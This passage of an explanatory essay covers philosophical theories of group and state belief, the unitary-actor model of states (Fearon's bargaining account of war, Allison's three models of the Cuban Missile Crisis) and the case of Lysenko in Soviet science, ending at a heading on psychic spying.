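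The company's conduct makes most sense if it believes that the paint is harmful and wants to hide this, since otherwise it would have no reason to prepare for lawsuits. The ministry is giving up its trains in 2030, which would leave it without a service for three years if it expected the railway to open in 2033. So an interpretivist will probably say that the ministry believes the railway will open in 2030. If it had quietly kept the trains until 2033, the interpretivist's answer would change, although the announcement and the officials' private opinions would be the same. The jury's belief is harder to identify, because its finding fits a belief that Smith was not driving, but also fits a belief that Smith was driving combined with a strong wish to obey the judge.

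Functionalists and interpretivists usually agree about such cases, but they can disagree about the town whose yellow light suits traffic at 40 miles an hour because a contractor copied the setting from another road. An interpretivist who looks only at conduct may conclude that the town believes traffic travels at 40. A functionalist can object that nothing inside the town's government represents that speed. *Explaining collective agency* proposes a middle course, in which interpreters still explain an organisation's conduct by its beliefs and desires but also take its internal workings into account. The border between the two camps is disputed. Strohmaier (2020), who argues for functionalism, counts List and Pettit as interpretivists.

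### Lies, reasons and secret beliefs

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey begins with lying. A tobacco company that calls cigarettes safe is lying only if it believes that they are not. If a group's belief were whatever its members had agreed to accept, the directors could make the lie disappear by agreeing to accept that cigarettes are safe. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Epistemology of Groups*, a review of Lackey's book, gives the definition that Lackey prefers. A group believes something if and only if

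1. a significant percentage of its operative members (roughly, those with the authority to act for it) believe it, and
2. adding together the bases of their beliefs gives a set that is "not substantively incoherent".

On this account, the paint company believes its paint is harmful and lies when it denies this. Gilbert's theory can imply the same if the directors committed themselves only to making a statement and still plan among themselves on the assumption that the paint is harmful. That conclusion is harder to draw from the theory if they also adopt the denial among themselves to escape blame.

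Lackey makes a similar complaint about theories that derive a group's beliefs from majority votes on the premises, because a group could switch to whichever voting rule gives the belief it wants. But the review points out that a group's charter can fix the rule. If the members then report their real opinions, they can't choose the result. Lackey's argument is therefore a problem for theories that make group belief voluntary, but not for every theory that allows a group to believe something its members don't.

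Lackey accepts that a group can assert something no member asserts, because people can authorise a spokesperson to speak for them. The same reasoning doesn't extend to group belief, since people can't authorise anyone to believe for them.

The second condition deals with members who agree for incompatible reasons. Suppose all members of a university department think one candidate is the best person to hire. Half of them want the department to thrive and think the candidate is the best teacher and researcher. The other half want to destroy the department and think the candidate is the worst teacher and researcher. If new evidence shows that the candidate teaches well, nobody can say whether it supports or undermines the department's belief. Lackey concludes that the department has no such belief.

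The review objects that milder versions of the problem are common. Some national security advisers may think a foreign country is stable because its economy is sound, while others think so because its politics are calm. Their reasons are compatible, so under Lackey's definition the group believes the country is stable. But if the economy collapses and the politics stay calm, it is again unclear what the group should conclude. Few governments would have many beliefs if their officials had to hold them for the same reasons.

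Lackey also has a theory of when a group's belief is justified. According to Brown's *Lackey on group justified belief and evidence*, the theory counts evidence that members should have had as well as evidence they do have. A ministry that never opens its own scientists' report might sincerely believe that a chemical is safe, but that belief wouldn't be justified.

*The Group Agent Account and the Pluralistic Ignorance Problem* (2025) challenges the first condition. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when everyone privately believes one thing, thinks everyone else believes the opposite, and therefore acts as if the opposite were true. The railway officials are in this position if each thinks the others really expect the line to open in 2030. On Lackey's definition, the ministry believes the line will open in 2033. But nobody would mention that date in a meeting, and the belief explains nothing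 the ministry does. Lackey accepts that a group's beliefs must be able to play a part in its deliberations, so this is a problem by Lackey's own standard.

The obvious fixes have problems too. If only openly expressed beliefs count, a company can acquire a belief when its directors repeat a convenient claim without caring whether it is true. If the expressions must also be sincere, a group of mathematicians doesn't believe that 2 + 2 = 4 until its members say so.

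Shokri proposes instead that a group believes something if a sufficient majority of its members believe it is true given certain considerations belonging to the group, and also believe that most of the others think so. This works well for the jury, since each juror can sincerely believe that, given the evidence the judge allowed, Smith was not driving. It also lets the friends believe that Banff is best given what everyone will accept. The ministry would have no belief about the railway, as long as its officials are only pretending to accept 2030 and don't know that their colleagues expect 2033.

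### The view that group belief is a useful fiction

The remaining option, the fiction view, is that groups have no beliefs and people talk as if they did because it is convenient. A reporter who writes that the markets are nervous doesn't think that markets have feelings. Unlike the summative view, the fiction view allows "the ministry believes" to be shorthand for an announcement and a later spending plan, whatever most officials believe. The strongest reason to accept it is that a full account of what the members think, what the rules require and who can overrule whom seems to leave nothing for a group belief to explain. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, raises the related question of whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals coordinate their intentions.

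Opponents answer that people hold groups responsible, and not just for convenience. In 1984 the US Department of Defense charged the chipmaker National Semiconductor with selling it badly tested chips and falsifying the records. The company accepted responsibility as a company, but no employee was liable. Someone who thinks group minds are a fiction can accept this result, because the law can hold a company responsible without implying that it has a mind, just as it lets companies own buildings.

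| View | Was Smith driving? | Is the paint harmful? | When will the railway open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summative | Yes | No, if all employees count | 2033 |
| Joint commitment | No | Yes, unless the directors adopt the denial among themselves | 2030 |
| Functionalist | No | Yes | 2030, while plans rely on it |
| Interpretivist | Probably no | Yes | 2030, while plans rely on it |
| Lackey | Yes | Yes | 2033 |
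| Useful fiction | No group belief | No group belief | No group belief |

The views mostly correspond to the three readings of "the government believes X". The summative view and Lackey's both concern the opinions of members, though not always the same members. Joint commitment is closest to the official position, and what functionalists and interpretivists count as belief is close to an operative assumption. The operative assumption is the most useful of the three for predicting what a state will do, which is a good reason to prefer the functionalist or interpretivist view for that purpose. Lackey's view is more useful for determining whether a minister misled parliament.

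### How much coherence a believer needs

To infer an agent's beliefs and desires from its actions, interpreters have to assume that it is roughly rational. When a government builds a flood wall, an observer will normally infer that it expects floods and wants to prevent the damage. But if an agent's beliefs and desires need not fit its actions at all, the government might equally expect a drought and want the town to flood, and the wall would be no evidence of what it believes or wants. Dennett advises starting with the assumption of perfect rationality, with no contradictory pairs of beliefs, and lowering the standard as the facts require.

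The philosopher David Lewis turned this into a claim about what belief is, using an argument that Smithies, Lennon and Samuels reconstruct in *Delusions and Madmen*. The word "belief" gets its meaning from the everyday theory that people use to explain one another's behaviour, much as "gluon" gets its meaning from particle physics. That theory describes beliefs as states that generally respond sensibly to perception and lead to sensible action. So anything with beliefs must be at least minimally rational.

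The minimum can't be very high, because people fail simple tests of logic. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had been a politically active student. Most people thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible. But this evidence doesn't refute Lewis's modest requirement, because psychologists who disagree about how badly people reason agree that people often reason well.

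People also hold contradictory beliefs for years without noticing. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, adapts an example from Lewis about a man called Magellan, who believes that Apple Street runs north to south, that Banana Street runs east to west, and that the two are parallel. He sometimes gives directions based on the first two beliefs and sometimes on the third, but he never thinks of all three together. One explanation is that his beliefs are in separate fragments, which guide him on different occasions. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, gives a more familiar case. A teacher learns that severe weather has cancelled the afternoon's classes, goes to the gym, and finds that it has closed too. The teacher had the information to expect this but hadn't put it together. Lai concludes that ordinary people don't have a single belief system that could meet a demand for overall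 consistency.

Norby thinks that fragments explain nothing. Saying that a belief guides Magellan when its fragment is active is circular, because "active" only means that the belief is guiding him. To predict which way he will send a tourist, we need to know what triggers each belief, and once we know that, we don't need the fragments.

This objection has much less force against governments. When the two ministries disagree about the chance of a flood, an observer who knows which one is in charge of flood walls and which of building permits can predict which figure will guide each decision. The fragments of a government have budgets and office buildings, so anyone can identify them without first watching what they do.

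It is harder to say whether the two ministries are fragments of one believer or two separate believers. Magellan's fragments belong to one person partly because, if a tourist asks him to draw a map, he will notice that they conflict and change his mind about something. A government passes a similar test if a dispute between ministries goes to the cabinet, the cabinet settles on one figure, and both ministries then use it. If each ministry keeps its own figure after the meeting, they are better described as two believers within one government. A government may pass this test on floods, where a disaster would embarrass everyone, and fail it on trade, so it may have beliefs of its own on some subjects and not on others.

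Smithies, Lennon and Samuels reject even the modest minimum of rationality that Lewis requires for belief. Human irrationality comes in degrees, and they argue that we can conceive of whole communities with beliefs far more irrational than any real person's. They think Lewis was wrong to define belief only by its role in explaining behaviour, because people also know their beliefs from the inside, as feelings of conviction. On this view, incoherence would not prevent a state from having beliefs. But the view may raise a worse objection, because it is much less clear that a state can feel convinced of anything.

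### The state as a person

International relations theorists routinely describe states as having interests, beliefs and identities. In *The state as person in international theory*, Wendt (2004) remarked that this was one of the few things almost everyone in the field agreed on. Wendt argued that states are real persons, not just figurative ones, and that they cannot be reduced to their individual members.

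*Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005) replies that probably no state has ever been the perfect corporate agent Wendt describes, and that such a state would be suspect if it existed. The first claim is well founded, since any large organisation can be expected to have conflicts of interest and subordinates who don't do what their superiors want (*Organizations as Actors*). But no human being is a perfect agent either, so imperfection alone doesn't show that states are not persons. The second claim is a separate moral worry, since someone could accept that a state is an agent and still deny that it deserves the loyalty or protection that people do.

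Other critics focus on Wendt's claim that states have a sense of self. Neumann (2004), in *Beware of organicism*, discusses the idea that this self is a narrative. A country's leaders and citizens may tell a story in which it has always stood up to bullies, and the story may affect whether it goes to war. Hone, in *The State-as-Person in International Relations Theory*, accepts that the state is a real social structure but treats its personhood as a metaphor, and locates its self and emotions in the way people talk. On that view, a proud nation need not have any pride beyond that of its citizens. The objection is convincing for emotions but weaker for beliefs, at least on a functionalist view, where anything that plays the role of a belief is one.

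These arguments are easy to confuse because belief, agency and consciousness usually occur together in people, though they can also occur separately. A person in a dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, but is neither acting nor conscious. A newborn baby may be conscious of hunger long before it has any beliefs. A state might have beliefs and act on them without feeling anything, as List and Pettit's theory allows.

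### Whether the United States is conscious

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel nonetheless argues that a materialist, someone who thinks that everything is physical, should take seriously the possibility that a state is conscious. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Rabbits are probably conscious, so consciousness doesn't require great intelligence.
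2. Aliens that behaved much as people do would probably be conscious, even if they had very different bodies. To deny this would be prejudice in favour of life on Earth.
3. Some of those aliens might consist of separate parts spread out in space, so a conscious being need not be in one piece.
4. The United States consists of separate parts spread out in space, and it has the features that materialists usually associate with consciousness.

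The argument depends most on the last step. For this purpose, Schwitzgebel treats the United States as a physical thing with people among its parts, much as a person has cells. The country processes vast amounts of information, pursues goals and responds to its environment. It also monitors itself, using language to count its population, report on its economy and criticise its own conduct.

In a summary of the argument, *New Paper in Draft* (2012), Schwitzgebel leaves open whether readers should accept its conclusion, give up materialism, look for a good reason to accept one without the other, or become more sceptical of this way of doing metaphysics.

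In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), the philosopher François Kammerer proposes, roughly, that a group isn't conscious if it behaves in complex ways only because its conscious members have the group in mind. American diplomats negotiate for the United States partly because they think about the United States, whereas a brain cell doesn't think about the brain. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, makes three objections. The principle may not rule out consciousness in every existing group, it makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members' heads, and it seems to have no motivation except to avoid the conclusion that the United States is conscious. The second objection is the most troubling. If the principle were true, two countries could behave identically, yet only one would be conscious,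 because their citizens were thinking about different things.

Even if the United States were conscious, it might not believe what its government announces. The conscious being in Schwitzgebel's argument is the whole country, including its companies, newspapers and people who voted against the government, and the White House would be only a small part of it. People sometimes say things they don't believe, and a conscious country could do the same.

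## When it helps to treat a state as one decision-maker

An analyst can try to predict what a state will do next without settling whether its beliefs are real. It may be enough to treat the state as a single decision-maker that has one set of goals and one estimate of each option's consequences, and picks the option that best serves those goals. Political scientists call this the unitary-actor model. Hardly anyone thinks it literally describes how governments work, but it saves effort, since someone studying how two states affect each other can rarely keep track of every ministry in both.

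### War between two rational states

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Man, the State, and War* (1959) that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". States have no authority above them that can punish them for fighting, as a government can punish its citizens. Waltz later developed this idea into neorealism, a theory that treats states as similar units whose behaviour depends mainly on how power is distributed among them. It is meant to predict broad patterns, such as states allying against a power that threatens to dominate them, rather than the details of any one state's policy.

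The lack of a world government leaves states free to fight but doesn't explain why they would want to. Fearon (1995) pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that war is costly for both sides, so two rational states should look for a deal that gives each what it could expect from fighting and spares them the cost. Suppose two states are dividing $100. If they fight, each has a 50% chance of taking all of it and pays $20 whoever wins. Fighting is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both should prefer any peaceful split that leaves each side with more than $30.

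More generally, let p be the chance that state A would win, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and B as fractions of what is at stake. Both states prefer peace to war whenever A's share x satisfies

p − a < x < p + b

As long as war would do both sides some harm, this range is never empty. The argument assumes that neither state likes gambling for its own sake and that the two can divide whatever they are disputing.

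Fearon finds two good reasons why rational states might still fail to reach the deal. One is that each knows things about its own army and determination that the other doesn't. If both are certain of victory, each expects $80 from a war, and no division of $100 will satisfy them both. They can't simply tell each other what they know, because a weak state would gain by claiming to be strong.

The other reason is that a state may be unable to commit to a bargain. Suppose that A and B divide $100 every year for three years, and that the winner of a war takes everything from then on. This year each has an even chance of winning, but from next year A's chance will be 90%. If B attacks now, it can expect half of $300 minus the $20 cost of fighting, or $130. If B waits, attacking next year will be worth 10% of $200 minus $20, or nothing, so A can keep all the money in the last two years. B therefore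 does better by attacking now, even if A offers it the whole $100 this year. Both would prefer an equal split every year, which would give each $150, but B has no reason to trust A to continue it.

Fearon suggests that this kind of problem helped cause the Winter War of 1939. Finland refused to give up some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because Finnish leaders expected the Soviet Union to use them to press for more. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, applies the same reasoning to states racing to build superintelligent AI and argues that commitment problems add to the risk of a pre-emptive attack. Some disputes do seem to be about things that nobody can divide, such as the Spanish throne in the quarrel that set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon doubts that such indivisibility explains many wars, because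 states can usually offer money or concessions on other issues, and Powell (2006) argues that these disputes are really commitment problems too.

The model also implies that, if secret information about armies often caused wars, a rival's refusal to back down in a crisis should make leaders less confident of winning, since it suggests that the rival is stronger than they thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this, although leaders often changed their minds about how willing a rival was to fight. The lack of such cases counts against the idea that states estimate military strength as a fully rational agent would. Fearon allows that limited reasoning may be a more important cause of disagreements about military strength than secrecy, and that domestic politics also matters, since the leaders who order a war seldom suffer its harms themselves.

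### Three explanations of a blockade

Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, imagined someone watching chess on a screen that shows only the moves. The watcher would naturally assume that a single player was trying to win. But after several games, the watcher might notice certain pieces repeating the same plan of attack and suspect that separate organisations were moving them by routine. Or a rook might make a move that lost its side a knight but left the rook as the main guard of that part of the board, which would suggest that several players with different aims were bargaining over the moves.

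Allison turned these suspicions into three models of government, which later formed the basis of his book *Essence of Decision* (1971). In the rational-actor model, the state chooses the best means to its goals. In the organisational-process model, a state's actions are the output of large organisations following their standard procedures. In the bureaucratic-politics model, they result from bargaining among officials with different interests and responsibilities. Allison used all three to explain why the United States responded to the Soviet missiles in Cuba with a naval blockade in October 1962.

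The rational-actor explanation of the blockade compares it with the other options. President Kennedy's advisers, a group of about fifteen known as the ExCom, considered six. Doing nothing would have meant accepting the missiles, and diplomacy would have given the Soviet Union time to finish them. A secret approach to Castro was pointless because Soviet troops controlled the missiles. An invasion meant fighting 20,000 Soviet troops. An air strike would have killed Russians without warning and invited an attack on Berlin. A blockade was firm but left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who could avoid a clash by keeping his ships away. It would also take place where the US Navy was strongest, and the United States could escalate later if it failed.

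This is a good account of why a blockade made sense, but it takes the timing and the list of options as given. The organisational-process model explains both. On 19 September, American intelligence chiefs wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. (American agencies made the opposite mistake about Iraq's weapons forty years later.) An agent had seen the back of a missile on 12 September, but the report did not reach headquarters until 21 September. On 4 October officials agreed to send a spy plane over western Cuba, but the CIA and the Air Force then argued about whose pilot should fly it. The plane that photographed the missiles did not go until 14 October.

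Routine also removed the main alternative to a blockade. Kennedy at first wanted a "surgical" air strike that would hit only the missiles. The Air Force instead drew on its existing plans for attacking Cuba and proposed at least 500 flights against missile sites, airfields and storage depots. It said it could not guarantee that a smaller strike would destroy more than 90% of its targets. The Air Force had classed the missiles as mobile, but a week later civilian experts worked out that moving them would take six days, and the surgical strike went back on the list of options. By then the blockade was in place. The ExCom had relied on a mistaken official estimate because none of its members checked it in time.

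The organisational-process model does not explain why Kennedy preferred a blockade to the large air strike, which was still available. Allison explained that choice by the politics of the ExCom. Republicans had made Cuba a central issue in that autumn's congressional elections, and in September Kennedy had publicly promised to act if offensive weapons appeared there. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, at first argued that the missiles hardly changed the military balance, because "a missile is a missile" wherever it stood. Even if he was right, this did not help a president who had promised to act. McNamara then backed the blockade as the mildest response that still looked strong. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, also supported it, fearing that a surprise attack would make the president another Tojo, the Japanese prime minister at the time of Pearl Harbor. So did Theodore Sorensen,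 the president's speechwriter. These three were the advisers Kennedy trusted most.

Allison thought the outcome depended on who took part in the deliberations. He argued that if the crisis had come in April 1961, before Robert Kennedy and Sorensen joined the inner circle on national security, the government would probably have chosen an air strike. Nobody can test this claim, which illustrates the model's main weakness. The evidence for the model is mostly participants' memories, and each participant saw only part of the bargaining. An analyst with enough anecdotes can attribute almost any decision to coalitions and rivalries.

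### What the critics and the archives changed

Allison worked mostly from memoirs, newspapers and congressional hearings. Kennedy had secretly recorded many of the ExCom's meetings, and the tapes became public in stages from the 1980s. Former officials also confirmed that the crisis ended with a secret bargain. On 27 October Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would withdraw its missiles from Turkey within a few months, as long as Moscow did not present this as a trade. In Allison's account, the president had rejected such a trade a week earlier because a crisis was no time for concessions. For years afterwards, the official position was that there had been no deal, and only a few members of the ExCom knew otherwise.

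The secret bargain makes the rational-actor model more plausible, since it suggests that one man was willing to override both his public position and most of his advisers. The organisational-process model has lost some of its support. The most dramatic example in Allison's essay of an organisation defying a president was his claim that the Navy never obeyed Kennedy's order to move the blockade closer to Cuba. He inferred this from where an American ship boarded a freighter, but historians who later studied the naval records dispute it.

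Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, argue that Allison also made the rational actor too simple. Allison looked for the one goal that best explained why the Soviet Union sent the missiles, and concluded that it was to improve its nuclear position. Later conferences between American and Soviet participants tended to confirm that this goal mattered. But a rational state can have several goals, and the Soviet Union may also have wanted to protect Cuba from invasion. Allison also said little in the model itself about how a state should allow for its rival's response.

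Allowing for that response can make a rational state look confused. In an example from Bendor and Hammond, the Soviet Union wants to install missiles only if American inspection is lax, and the United States wants to inspect closely only if missiles are on the way. Each side could exploit a fixed policy by the other, so both do best to be unpredictable. An observer who sees a state inspect closely one month and barely at all the next might suspect that its ministries disagree, even though a single rational player would act the same way.

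Against the organisational-process model, Bendor and Hammond object that simple rules do not always produce simple behaviour. Allison recommended predicting that an organisation will do tomorrow roughly what it is doing today. Suppose, however, that an agency sets each year's figure x by the rule

next x = 3.7 × x × (1 − x)

Starting from 0.4, the figures run 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, 0.913 and never settle. No real agency uses this rule, but it shows that an organisation can follow its procedures exactly and still be unpredictable to an observer.

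Organisations can also be more capable than the people in them. When the US Navy developed the Polaris missile, it had several teams work independently on the same essential component. If each of three teams has a 50% chance of finishing on time, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The same routines that delayed the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba also made it possible to photograph them from 14 miles up.

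The bureaucratic-politics model has the most serious problem, because it is not clear that the president needed to bargain with anyone. Presidents appoint their senior officials and can dismiss them. Bendor and Hammond found little sign of bargaining in Allison's own account of the ExCom, where everyone seemed to know that the decision was Kennedy's. The ExCom's members argued fiercely, but they may all have wanted to get rid of the missiles without a nuclear war and disagreed about how to do it. If so, the arguments were a way of forming one belief rather than a contest between several players.

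A revised edition of *Essence of Decision* appeared in 1999, with Philip Zelikow as co-author. According to Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, it did not explain the crisis and left some of the original's conceptual problems unresolved. Allison's three models have probably lasted because they help analysts decide where to look. They are less useful for choosing between explanations, since a single decision can be sensible, routine and the product of an argument at once.

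### Why the parts of a government diverge

Much of the organisational-process model comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who held that people have bounded rationality. They try to choose well but don't have the time or knowledge to examine every option, so they rely on habits and settle for something good enough. Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1947) presents organisations as the remedy, because they divide a large problem into parts that individuals can manage and give each person the relevant information. But each office then learns about a different part of the world. A health department that counts patients and a tax office that counts taxpayers may arrive at different figures for a town's population, even if both are careful.

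The political scientist Charles Lindblom described in 1959 how officials "muddle through" by comparing current policy with a few small changes to it. This is sensible when nobody can foresee the effects of a large change, because small mistakes are easier to notice and reverse. But policies that started out different and change only slightly each year can stay inconsistent for decades. Allison gives an example of how strongly existing work can shape what an organization does. In March 1940 George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, asked for a new branch to evaluate intelligence. The intelligence staff grew, but the new people mostly joined work already under way, and at the end of 1941 the staff was still mainly concerned with subversion at home.

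Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. The admiral in command there had received a warning of war, news that Japanese embassies were destroying their codes, and a report that the local consul was burning papers. Allison argues that a rational actor with this information would have moved the fleet out of the harbour, sent up air patrols, staffed the warning centre and alerted the Army. The Navy did none of this, and acted on 7 December much as it had on 6 December. Anyone who insisted on the unitary-actor model would have to assume either mass incompetence or a conspiracy.

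Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed a still looser model in 1972, based partly on observing universities. In their garbage can model, problems, ready-made solutions and people with time to spare move through an organisation separately. Its decisions depend on which of them happen to be present when an occasion for a decision arises, so a solution can be older than the problem it is used to solve. The model fits the American military in 1962 quite well. The Joint Chiefs of Staff already had plans for removing Castro and saw the missiles as an occasion to use those plans.

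A further difficulty with legislatures is that their members are elected to represent competing views. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle's 1992 paper, *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*, calls legislative intent an oxymoron. Members vote for the same bill for different reasons, and when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the result may depend on who controls the agenda. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, notes that otherwise opposed schools of legal thought agree that Congress has no actual intention about most of the hard questions that reach the courts.

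Numbers alone can't be the reason, though, because a company's shareholders are also a "they". Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees that legislative intent is a fiction but offers a better explanation, that Congress lacks a corporation's structure for delegating decisions. A company can let its chief executive decide what its policy means, but no member of Congress has the authority to say what a statute means on behalf of everyone who voted for it. *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* replies that Congress plainly does make decisions, and that a court can work out what a decision meant from how Congress reached it, without imagining a mind behind it. The dispute matters in practice because one version of the major questions doctrine, which Postell describes in *Does the Major Questions Doctrine Get Congress Right?*, limits the powers of federal agencies on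 the ground that Congress does not intend to hand over major questions in obscure language.

The philosopher Daniel Little argues in *The mind of government* that the executive branch is not unified either. Instead of asking what American policy towards Africa is, Little says, people should ask separately about the policies of the State Department, the Defense Department, the CIA and so on, each of which has subdivisions with their own priorities. Little says a large organisation is more like a slime mould, an organism with no brain or central control, than like the program that controls a factory. But Little concedes that units at every level form something like beliefs, plans and decisions.

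Sometimes the whole government does too. Little's example is the US ban on the pesticide DDT in 1972. Campaigners raised the alarm, outside scientists studied the chemical, and the Environmental Protection Agency assessed their findings and weighed public health against farming, forestry and malaria control. The agency's head then made a decision that became the government's. Little contrasts this with cases in which a president acts on gut instinct, and the government has a belief only in the sense that one powerful person has imposed it.

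Little's slime mould comparison may fit better than the argument required. Some species live as separate cells while food is plentiful and gather into a single crawling body when it runs out.

### Where the model predicts well and where it fails

A government is more likely to behave like one agent under four conditions. When few people make the decision, they can compare what they know and settle on one estimate. A clear threat draws their attention to the same problem. Quick feedback exposes a false belief before separate offices have built plans on it. And if the decision-makers share a goal, they have less reason to hide information from one another. Bendor and Hammond report that Kohl (1975) tested several accounts of how presidents deal with their subordinates and found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when presidents and their closest aides paid little attention to an issue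 or had no clear view of it.

Deterrence between nuclear powers meets these conditions fairly well. Only a handful of people can order an attack, and nearly all of them want their country to survive. Allison draws two predictions from the unitary-actor model for cases where each side could retaliate after a first strike. Neither side will start a nuclear war, but limited wars will become more likely because each side knows that the other also wants to avoid escalation. No state has used a nuclear weapon against another nuclear power, and India and Pakistan fought a limited war in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

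That record is respectable but not conclusive, because there have been few serious crises and the other models can also explain the restraint. A war could also begin in a way that the unitary-actor model leaves out. According to Allison, Tsar Nicholas II could only mobilise the whole Russian army or none of it in 1914, because the army had no workable procedure for mobilising part of it. Allison argues that if the Tsar had understood what full mobilisation would lead to, he would have known he was choosing war.

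The model does much worse at predicting when a losing state will stop fighting. A unitary rational state should give up once it expects to lose more than it gains by fighting on. Allison looked at five surrenders, and all of them came after that point. Five cases are not many, but there are good reasons to expect the delay. Armies report on their own performance and tend to exaggerate it, so leaders learn late that they are losing. Officials who have staked their careers on a war rarely conclude that it was a mistake, while others may have thought it futile from the start. The state then surrenders only when power passes from the first group to the second.

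Allison proposed the war in Vietnam, which was still going on, as a test. On the unitary-actor model, American bombing should have made North Vietnam more likely to surrender by making the war more damaging to continue. On the bureaucratic-politics model, surrender would follow a change in Hanoi's leaders or in their relative power. Ho Chi Minh died in 1969, the bombing continued on and off until 1973, and North Vietnam won the war in 1975. Its leaders probably valued victory more than the Americans assumed, as a defender of the unitary-actor model can reply, but a goal inferred from their choice to keep fighting can't be used to predict that choice.

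### Governments and firms

Economists have long treated the firm as a single agent that maximises profit, and this treatment suits firms better than governments. A company can dismiss an engineer who rejects its plans, and people with strong objections are unlikely to apply. The engineer can usually find other work. A government can't dismiss citizens who reject its goals, and most of them could not easily move to another country. If enough of them agree, they can win the next election and use the same ministries to pursue the opposite goals. Companies also have a narrower task. They rely on courts and laws that somebody else provides, while a government has to create those laws for people who disagree about religion, taxes and schools.

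Presidents often struggle to change anything even inside the executive branch, where they have some power to hire and fire. Franklin Roosevelt complained that trying to change the Navy was "like punching a feather bed", because the bed ended up just as it had been before.

Governments and firms differ in degree. Allison took much of the organisational-process model from research by Richard Cyert and James March on business firms, which also have routines, rival departments and conflicting goals. The power to dismiss people does not always settle a dispute either. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Within days Altman was back and most of the board had gone.

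A government that includes people who disagree with it, though, will inevitably seem somewhat inconsistent. A construction firm can replace a surveyor who thinks a road should go somewhere else. But a council that wants to build the road has to hear the residents who oppose it, and may have to pay for the inquiry at which they argue against its plan.

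## Four cases of mistaken official belief

A government can also silence the people who disagree with it, which makes its beliefs look more consistent without making them truer. The Soviet state did this to its geneticists when it backed Lysenko. Three later cases involved much less force: an American attempt to spy by psychic means, Iraq's purchase of fake bomb detectors, and the American estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002. The people involved included sincere believers, a convicted fraudster, and some who only thought an idea was worth trying.

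### Lysenko and Soviet farming

Lysenko became known for vernalisation, chilling the seed of winter crops so that farmers could sow it in spring. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) reports that in 1929 four Soviet plant scientists called the technique promising but advised thorough testing before farms adopted it. In 1931 the government ordered farms to use it anyway. By 1935 the technique had proved very laborious and sometimes harmful, because fewer of the chilled seeds germinated, and Lysenko blamed enemies for these problems.

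Officials wanted quick results because people were starving. About 6 million died in the famine of 1932–33, after the state had forced peasants onto collective farms and seized their grain. Lysenko offered to produce new crop varieties in two or three years instead of the geneticists' four or five. Hunger therefore helped to create his career, regardless of how his methods later affected harvests. In late 1946, during another famine, Stalin gave Lysenko seeds of a branching wheat that farms had already tried without success. Lysenko promised a yield of 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when farms normally got 700 or 800, and 2,000 in an exceptionally good year.

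Stalin probably believed in Lysenko sincerely. He thought, as Lysenko taught, that living things pass on traits they acquire during their lives. When Stalin returned on 27 July 1948 after ten days away through illness, his first visitors were Lysenko and the party leader Georgy Malenkov, who wanted approval for Lysenko's report on the state of biology (Medvedev 2003, *Stalin och Lysenko*). Stalin edited the report, which someone who only wanted a slogan would be unlikely to do. Among other changes, he deleted a section on the falsity of "bourgeois biology", because he rejected the idea that each class has its own science (*August 1948 Session of VASKhNIL*, on Kris Yotam's wiki).

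Parts of the state disagreed until the last moment. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, who ran the science section of the party's Central Committee, attacked Lysenko in a speech to party officials. Zhdanov then had to write a letter of repentance, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*. That summer Lysenko presented the report at a week-long meeting of the agricultural academy, where 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. In his closing remarks, published as *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948), he said that the Central Committee "has examined my report and approved it". Three of the eight defenders recanted immediately, and all but one of the others did so later. Before the end of August, a resolution of the Academy of Sciences, *Party Control of Science* (1948), condemned genetics as reactionary and "anti-national".

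Lysenko's doctrine was now plainly the official position, but it's hard to know what most of the relevant officials thought, because honesty was so dangerous. The state had shot 12 of the agricultural academy's 52 full members in 1936–38, and the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov had starved to death in prison in 1943. His brother Sergei, the president of the Academy of Sciences, falsified his preferences under this extreme pressure. He publicly endorsed Lysenko's ideas in August 1948 but wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful". The breeder Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetic methods to produce a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat, but he told the meeting that the work rested on Lysenko's doctrine. Some leading breeders therefore worked on the assumption that genetics was true.

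The mass dismissals of biologists followed the meeting. The harm to harvests is harder to measure, because collectivisation and drought also reduced them. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's control of biology. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but remained a personal adviser to Khrushchev, Stalin's successor. Geneticists found shelter in physics institutes. The government's support for Lysenko ended only when Khrushchev lost power in 1964, more than thirty years after the order to vernalise.

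### Psychic spying

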